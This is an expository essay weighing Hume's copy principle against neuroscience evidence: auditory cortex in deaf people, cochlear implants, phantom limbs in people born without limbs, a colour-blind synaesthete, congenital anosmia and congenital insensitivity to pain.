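Vision also reaches the auditory areas of deaf people. Finney, Fine and Dobkins (2001), in *Visual stimuli activate auditory cortex in the deaf*, found that an area on the right side responded to what deaf people saw. This area included part of the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex. Researchers still dispute whether the primary auditory cortex takes part. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* points out that it is small and lies in slightly different places in different people,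 so averaging many brains can blur it with its neighbours. Scott, Karns and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced peripheral visual processing in congenitally deaf humans*, addressed this problem and concluded that it does contribute to seeing things at the edge of view, which people born deaf often do unusually well.

In deaf cats, the brain's auditory areas contribute to vision. Deaf cats are better than hearing cats at detecting slow movement and at locating things in their peripheral vision. Tal and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily switching off one auditory area removed the first advantage, and switching off another removed the second.

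The auditory cortex also affects what people born deaf see. In a 2012 experiment by Christina Karns and colleagues, participants saw a single flash of light while feeling two puffs of air on the face. Deaf people tended to see two flashes. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, reported that those whose primary auditory cortex responded most strongly to touch were also the most susceptible to the illusion. If activity in the auditory cortex always felt like sound, some of them might have mentioned a noise, but they reported flashes.

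Tal and colleagues complicated this picture in 2026. They showed 15 people born deaf and 14 hearing people flickering checkerboard patterns in different parts of the visual field. In the hearing group, the auditory cortex showed no consistent change. In the deaf group, its activity usually fell below the resting level. In the early auditory areas of the right hemisphere, for instance, it fell in 13 of the 15 deaf participants and six of the 14 hearing ones. Having worn hearing aids made no difference there.

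The reduced activity may carry information about where a pattern is. An earlier analysis, which used some of the same data, found that a computer could identify a pattern's location from activity in the deaf participants' primary auditory cortex. Tal and colleagues then mapped responses in two deaf people and one hearing person in more detail. In the deaf participants' auditory areas, most of the responses that varied with location were reductions. Neuroscience News' *Redefining Neuroplasticity Through Selective Deactivation* says that the reductions "precisely map" the location of what people see. With only two deaf participants, the map is promising but preliminary. The reductions also conflict with *Language and Sensory Neural Plasticity in the Superior Temporal Cortex*, in which a checkerboard increased activity in auditory areas on the right.

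Alessio Fracasso, a member of the 2026 team, suggests that reducing activity might filter out irrelevant information or help people attend to what they see. If so, an auditory area could influence sight without contributing any experience of its own. Tal's participants only looked at the patterns, so the study doesn't show whether they noticed any experience besides seeing.

Deafness may not change the auditory cortex in the same way that blindness changes the visual cortex. *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that the visual cortex of blind people joins the brain regions that become active in almost any demanding task, while the auditory cortex of deaf people does not. If this holds up, the general role of the visual cortex has changed more than that of the auditory cortex, and the auditory cortex might be better able to serve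 hearing if signals from the ear arrive late.

### Hearing through an implant

For many people born deaf, a cochlear implant provides the first signals from the ear. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor converts it into electrical pulses. Electrodes inside the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, use these pulses to stimulate the auditory nerve directly. Common models have at most 22 electrodes, arranged in a row. Children now often receive an implant at around their first birthday, and many of them learn to speak and understand speech well.

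Cochlear implants usually work less well the later a child born deaf receives them. In 2002, Anu Sharma and colleagues measured how long the brain took to respond to a speech sound in 104 children born deaf who had used implants for at least six months. Most of those implanted before about three and a half had brain responses with normal timing for their age. Nearly all those implanted after seven had delayed responses, and results varied among those implanted between these ages.

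Touch and vision may compete with the signals from a cochlear implant. NIH suggested that Karns's findings could help clinicians improve the hearing of children born deaf who receive implants after the age of three or four. *Somatosensory Cross-Modal Reorganization in Children With Cochlear Implants* reports that vibration activates auditory areas in children who already use an implant. Some clinicians have feared that learning a sign language makes this competition worse. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* argues that no evidence supports this fear. It also argues that there is one deadline for hearing and another for learning any language, so a child who waits years for an implant without signing may miss both.

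Adults born deaf who receive a cochlear implant generally learn to detect sounds, and many find lip-reading easier, but few understand speech by listening alone. Those with some residual hearing and years of education in spoken language tend to do better. These results are a problem for Hume's prediction about people who gain a missing sense, because a person can have a sensation without understanding it.

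It is hard to establish what the first sounds through an implant are like for people born deaf. The best-known case is Joanne Milne, a British woman reported to have been deaf since birth, whose implant was switched on in 2014, when she was 39 or 40. A film of the appointment shows her crying as an audiologist reads out the days of the week. Stories like hers usually describe the person as hearing for the first time and rarely mention what they had heard through hearing aids. Someone who had heard muffled speech for years would recognise something familiar in an odd new form.

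Clinicians have found that some adults born profoundly deaf first describe the signal from a cochlear implant as something they feel, such as a vibration or a pressure in the head, and only later call it sound. Some of this may be actual bodily sensation, because an electrode can also stimulate the nearby facial nerve and make a muscle twitch. Audiologists then switch that electrode off or turn it down. The person may also be having a new auditory experience and describing it with the closest words they have, as the achromatopsia patients did when they said that red seemed to glow. Or the experience could really resemble touch at first and change with practice, because the auditory cortex has spent decades responding to touch.

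Even if these adults come to hear, their experience would not decide between dominance and deference. An implant uses the auditory nerve, so the signal has its usual source and destination, and both theories predict sound. Children born without a cochlea or an auditory nerve provide a stricter test of whether hearing needs any early input. Surgeons have given some of them an implant on the brainstem, further along the pathway. A number of them have learned to detect sounds, and a few have gone on to understand some speech. Most were only a few years old when they received the implant, too young to say how their experience before it compared with their experience after.

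## Do people ever have experiences of what they were born without?

Hume's copy principle would fail if even one person had a simple experience of a kind their senses had never supplied. Most of the candidates are weak. There is no clear case in which stimulating the visual cortex produced an experience of light in someone who had never perceived any. People born deaf in one ear seem not to develop tinnitus there, and each report of sight near death rests on one person's memory of a single extraordinary event. Some people born without an arm or a leg feel the missing limb, and these cases are stronger candidates.

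### Limbs that never grew

Nearly everyone who loses a limb still feels it for a time, which neurologists call having a phantom limb. Melzack and Katz, in *Amputation and phantom limb pain*, describe phantoms that swing as the person walks, or that still wear a tight ring. Such details could be a kind of memory, but a phantom limb in someone born without that limb could not be a memory of having it.

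According to the review *Incarnation and animation* (Hilti and Brugger, 2009), the physiologist Gabriel Valentin made this argument in 1836. He described four people, each born with one incomplete arm, who all felt the missing parts. When he pressed on particular nerves in the stump, they felt tingling in the phantom fingers that those nerves would normally supply, though they could hardly have known which nerves supply which fingers. His work went unnoticed for more than a century. In 1915, the neurologist Arnold Pick stated without evidence that people born without a limb have no phantom of it. Later writers repeated the claim, and Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) complain that some researchers did not ask such people whether they felt anything.

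In the best-known count, Ronald Melzack and colleagues reported in 1997 that 15 of 76 people born without all or part of a limb had phantoms, as did 26 of 49 who had lost a limb before the age of six. Other counts are lower. *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees* (Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues, 1998) reports phantoms in two of 27 young people born without a limb, compared with 23 of 33 who had lost one through surgery or an accident. The group studies that Hilti and Brugger list add up to 53 cases among 372 people, or about 14 percent. Hilti and Brugger give 16.1 percent, apparently because they added seven phantoms from single-case reports without adding those seven people to the total examined.

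Phantom pain is rarer still, although survey results differ. Diers, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of phantom phenomena in congenital and early-life amputees*, found little of it among 99 German adults born without part of a limb. *Characteristics of phantom limb pain in U.S. civilians and service members* (2022) reports that it is common even among people born without a limb, though milder than in amputees. Some respondents may have meant stump pain, which a third of the young people born without a limb had in Wilkins's study.

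At least some of these phantom limbs are probably genuine. Sceptics suspect that interviewers suggested the idea, especially to children, but some of the reports are unlike anything an interviewer would suggest or a person would wish for. One person felt a thumb and a little finger with nothing between them. Others first felt the limb after a minor injury to the stump or when an acupuncturist put a needle into it.

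### Folding arms that aren't there

In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues published the most detailed study of such a person. A.Z., a university-educated woman of 44, was born without forearms or legs and had felt a complete body for as long as she could remember. She felt her phantom hands and feet more vividly than her forearms and lower legs, and some of the toes were missing. When asked to fold her phantom arms, she said that the left one was on top and that putting the right one on top felt "extremely awkward", as folding their arms the other way does for most people. She also looked at drawings of hands and rated how vividly she could feel her own fingers in each position. Her ratings resembled those of people with hands, including a very low one for a position that the ring finger cannot take.

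When Brugger's team applied magnetic pulses over the area of her brain that controls movement and processes touch, she felt sensations in the phantom hand and fingers on the opposite side. When she moved the phantom hand in a scanner, areas involved in planning movement became active, but the primary areas for movement and touch did not.

The result looks like what Hume's opponents hoped to find in people born blind, a sensation from a part of the brain that never had its normal input. But A.Z. may be unusual even among people born without limbs. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports on four people who had never felt a phantom hand. Similar pulses moved the muscles of their stumps but did not make them feel one. The paper also notes that A.Z. never felt the quick twitch that amputees describe, and often felt the hand move long after the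 pulse. The pulses may therefore have prompted an experience she could already have without them.

Another test relied less on A.Z.'s descriptions. When two pictures of a hand in different positions alternate on a screen, viewers see one hand moving between them. If the pictures alternate quickly, people with hands see it take the shortest path, even if no real hand could follow it. At slower speeds, they see it take a longer, possible path. A.Z. saw the same change. C.L., who was also born without arms but had never felt phantoms, saw the impossible path at every speed. The comparison involves only two people, but it suggests that A.Z.'s phantoms are connected with how she perceives other people's bodies.

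### A built-in body or a borrowed one

Melzack explains this by proposing that the brain contains a network, which he calls the neuromatrix, that generates the experience of having a body. Melzack and Katz hold that genes lay down this network and experience then modifies it. Signals from the body can trigger or adjust its output, but "are not essential for any of the qualities of experience". This claim directly contradicts Hume, at least for bodily sensation.

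Discover's *Can a Limb That Never Existed Become a Phantom Limb?* describes a case that seems to support Melzack. R.N. was born with a right hand that had no index finger and only a rudimentary thumb. After a car crash at 18, she had the hand amputated, and more than 35 years later she felt a phantom hand with five movable fingers. But R.N. had seen other people's hands, and presumably her own left hand, all her life, so she did not need to inherit the idea of an index finger.

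Brain scans are evidence against a complete built-in map, at least in the main area for touch. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* reports on people who tried to move each finger of a missing hand. In 18 amputees, trying to move each finger still produced a distinct pattern of activity, much as in people with two hands, even in three who hardly felt a phantom. In 13 people born with one hand, it produced no distinct patterns. Because people who have never had a hand may not know how to try to move it, the researchers also measured activity in the same area while participants moved the hand they had. The patterns were again weaker in those born with one hand. The brain seems to need a hand to develop this map but not to keep it. However, none of the 13 had phantoms, so the study leaves open whether people like A.Z. have such a map, or one elsewhere in the brain.

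Another explanation is that people born without a limb come to feel a phantom by watching other people's limbs. One woman born without arms and legs wrote that she felt her sister's movements as well as seeing them. *Mapping the Invisible Hand* (Longo, Long and Haggard, 2012) treats this and inborn organisation as the main rival views. Watching might teach someone the shape of a hand and how it moves, and A.Z.'s planning areas are of a kind that also respond when people watch movements. But nearly everyone born without a limb watches other people's, as C.L. had watched hands for 43 years, and most never feel a phantom.

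Artificial limbs might also contribute to phantom limbs, since amputees' phantoms often take the shape of the prosthesis. *A critical review of congenital phantom limb cases and a developmental theory* (2006) combines several influences and proposes that people learn their body image from experience both before and after birth. *Hand-mouth coordination, congenital absence of limb, and evidence for innate body schemas* proposes that phantoms come from the inborn circuits that bring a hand to the mouth, which a fetus uses to suck its thumb. Hilti and Brugger object that this cannot explain phantom legs. They also object to the idea that a phantom copies the limb on the other side, because people who lack both limbs can have phantoms too.

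No explanation accounts for every case, and several may be partly right. The choice between them has limited bearing on Hume's view, because people born without a limb still have a working sense of touch and a sense of their body's position. A.Z. had felt pressure, tingling and movement in her shoulders and upper arms. A phantom hand puts these familiar kinds of sensation in a new place, much as Hume allowed the mind to imagine a golden mountain by combining a familiar colour with a familiar shape. It would contradict him only if the feeling that a sensation is in a finger were a simple quality that no other part of the body could supply.

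Dreams also suggest that a missing limb is unlike a missing sense. *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* (Diers, Schredl and colleagues, 2025) reports adults' estimates, from memory, of how often their bodies were intact in dreams. Of 50 people who were born without part of a limb and had no later surgery on it, 15 recalled such dreams, compared with 20 of 38 who had lost a limb at five or six. The proportion rises with age at the loss, much as visual dreams are more common in people who went blind later, but it is above zero even in people born without part of a limb. However, the dreamers may have seen themselves with two hands without feeling the second, and they had always had sight.

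Hurley and Noë asked whether a touch on the face would also feel like a touch on the phantom hand in someone born without the hand, as it does in some amputees, but they did not know. If it did, the cortex that normally serves the hand might have a fixed character without ever having received a signal from a hand, which would be a case of dominance from birth. However, they assumed that input from the face takes over the missing hand's cortex, and this has since become doubtful. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* reports no sign that the area for the lips expands into the area for the lost hand.

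### Colours seen only on numbers

A colour that someone had never seen through their eyes would be a more serious problem for Hume, because he counted colours as simple. In 2001, Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard described a man with synaesthesia who saw colours on printed numbers. He was partly colour-blind because of a fault in the cones of his retinas. He said that he never saw some of these number colours in the world, and he called them "Martian colours".

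Ramachandran and Hubbard propose that synaesthesia of this kind arises because the brain area that recognises the shapes of numbers lies next to one that processes colour, and the first activates the second. In this man, a number could activate the colour area without the difference between signals that his cones failed to provide. His cortex might then produce a colour he could not see with his eyes. This would be dominance in cortex that had never received the relevant signal from the eyes.

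A single report, like that of the colour-blind synaesthete who described "Martian" colours, can show that the idea is coherent and worth testing, but not much more. Colour-blindness is often partial, so he may have seen the colours faintly in strong light or on large surfaces. Synaesthetic colours can also look strange to people with ordinary colour vision, perhaps because they seem to belong to a letter or number rather than a surface, so "Martian" might describe this strangeness rather than a new hue. He also had no way to show anyone the colour he meant.

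Researchers could test part of his claim. Hurley and Noë describe an experiment in which Ramachandran hid a shape made of 5s among mirror-image 2s. Other people could not see the shape, but synaesthetes saw it at once because the two numbers had different colours for them. Later experiments found a smaller advantage for synaesthetes. To test the colour-blind man, researchers would need two numbers whose colours, for him, differed only in a way that he could not detect in paint. If he still found hidden shapes faster than other people, the colours would really differ for him, though researchers would still not know what they looked like.

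Even if his report is accurate, he resembles Hume's man with the missing shade of blue more than someone born blind. He had seen light, dark and many hues all his life, and his colour cortex had developed with that input. Megan Steven and Colin Blakemore reported in 2004 that synaesthetic colours can persist for years in people who have gone blind, but the people they described had all once seen colour. There seems to be no comparable report from anyone born totally blind.

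### A sense that nobody noticed was missing

People born without a sense of smell fit Hume's rule, and many do not discover that they lack it until late childhood or their teens. They hear others praise the smell of bread and learn to do the same. They can taste sweet, salty, sour and bitter things, and feel the sting of ammonia and the coolness of menthol through a different nerve, so they still sense something from food and cleaning products. They do not sense a blank where smells should be, just as sighted people do not see a blank behind their heads.

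Fluent talk about smells is weak evidence of experience, as is blind people's use of visual words. People also do not always notice that an experience is missing. In 2012, Ilona Croy and colleagues found that the daily lives of people born without a sense of smell differed only slightly from those of people who could smell. People born without the sense had more household accidents, felt less secure in social situations and had a higher risk of depressive symptoms.

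Scans of people born without smell often show that the olfactory bulbs, which receive signals from the nose, are small or missing. But in 2019, Tali Weiss, Noam Sobel and colleagues described women who had no visible olfactory bulbs and could smell normally. A brain scan is therefore not always enough to establish that someone cannot have a kind of experience.

### Pain for the first time

Some people are born unable to feel pain, and they injure themselves badly because nothing warns them to stop. One inherited form comes from a nonworking gene for Nav1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerve cells use to send signals. People with this form also tend to have no sense of smell, because the nerve cells in the nose need the same channel.

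In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how well 12 people born insensitive to pain understood other people's pain. When they watched clips of accidents that did not show the victim's reaction, they rated the pain as less severe than other viewers did, and their ratings varied more. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other viewers. Danziger's team concluded that people can recognise pain in others and feel for them without having felt it themselves. The patients relied more on visible reactions, much as people born blind rely on what they know about an object to infer its colour. Their understanding of other people's pain is not evidence that they know what pain feels like.

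In 2016, Tim Salomons and colleagues reported that pressing hard on the skin of two people who had never felt pain activated the same brain areas as it did in people who found it painful. These areas, known as the "pain matrix", can evidently be active without pain, so a brain scan would not have settled the matter either.

In 2015, Michael Minett, John Wood and colleagues reported that a 39-year-old woman without working Nav1.7 channels had felt pain for the first time. They had found that mice without the channel produce unusually large amounts of the body's own opioids, which suppress pain as morphine does. Naloxone, a drug used to reverse opioid overdoses, restored much of the mice's sensitivity to pain. When the researchers gave it to the woman, she felt pain from heat that would hurt other people.

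Before the experiment, she seemed to lack the capacity for pain. She had it all along, but the missing channel and the opioids had blocked it. Going thirty-nine years without an experience therefore does not prove that the brain cannot produce it. The case does not contradict Hume, because she felt pain only when a painful stimulus could have its usual effect. It also does not represent everyone with the condition. McDermott and colleagues found in 2019 that people without working Nav1.7 channels lacked pain-sensing nerve endings in the outer skin, which naloxone could not replace.

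### What an exception would need

The woman's case suggests that having a working pathway in the brain matters more than having used it before. The colour-blind man's case is similar if Ramachandran and Hubbard are right, since his cones were faulty but his colour cortex was not. It is unclear whether the pathway still works in someone born blind, because nobody can be sure that a pathway works until it produces the experience. Naloxone provided that test for pain, but there is no equivalent drug for blindness.

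When the usual signal is absent, having had similar experiences seems to matter. A.Z. had felt touch elsewhere on her body, and the colour-blind man had seen other colours. Similar experiences are not enough by themselves, as the apparent lack of tinnitus in ears deaf from birth suggests. They may not be necessary when the usual signal does arrive, because the woman given naloxone had felt warmth and pressure but never pain.

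Activity before birth could also prepare the brain. A fetus moves its hands to its mouth from about the twelfth week of pregnancy, so someone who lost a limb later in the womb may have had some experience of it. A limb that is entirely absent usually stopped forming before the eighth week, so it could not have sent signals from such movements, although the nervous system might still have sent commands to it. Comparing phantom limbs in these two groups would show how much the signals matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

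A similar comparison is possible for sight, between people whose retinas failed after birth and people born without eyes. The layout of the early visual areas does not depend on signals from the retina, but it is unknown whether the capacity to see light depends on them. If a person born without eyes saw a phosphene, that would be the clearest counterexample to Hume.
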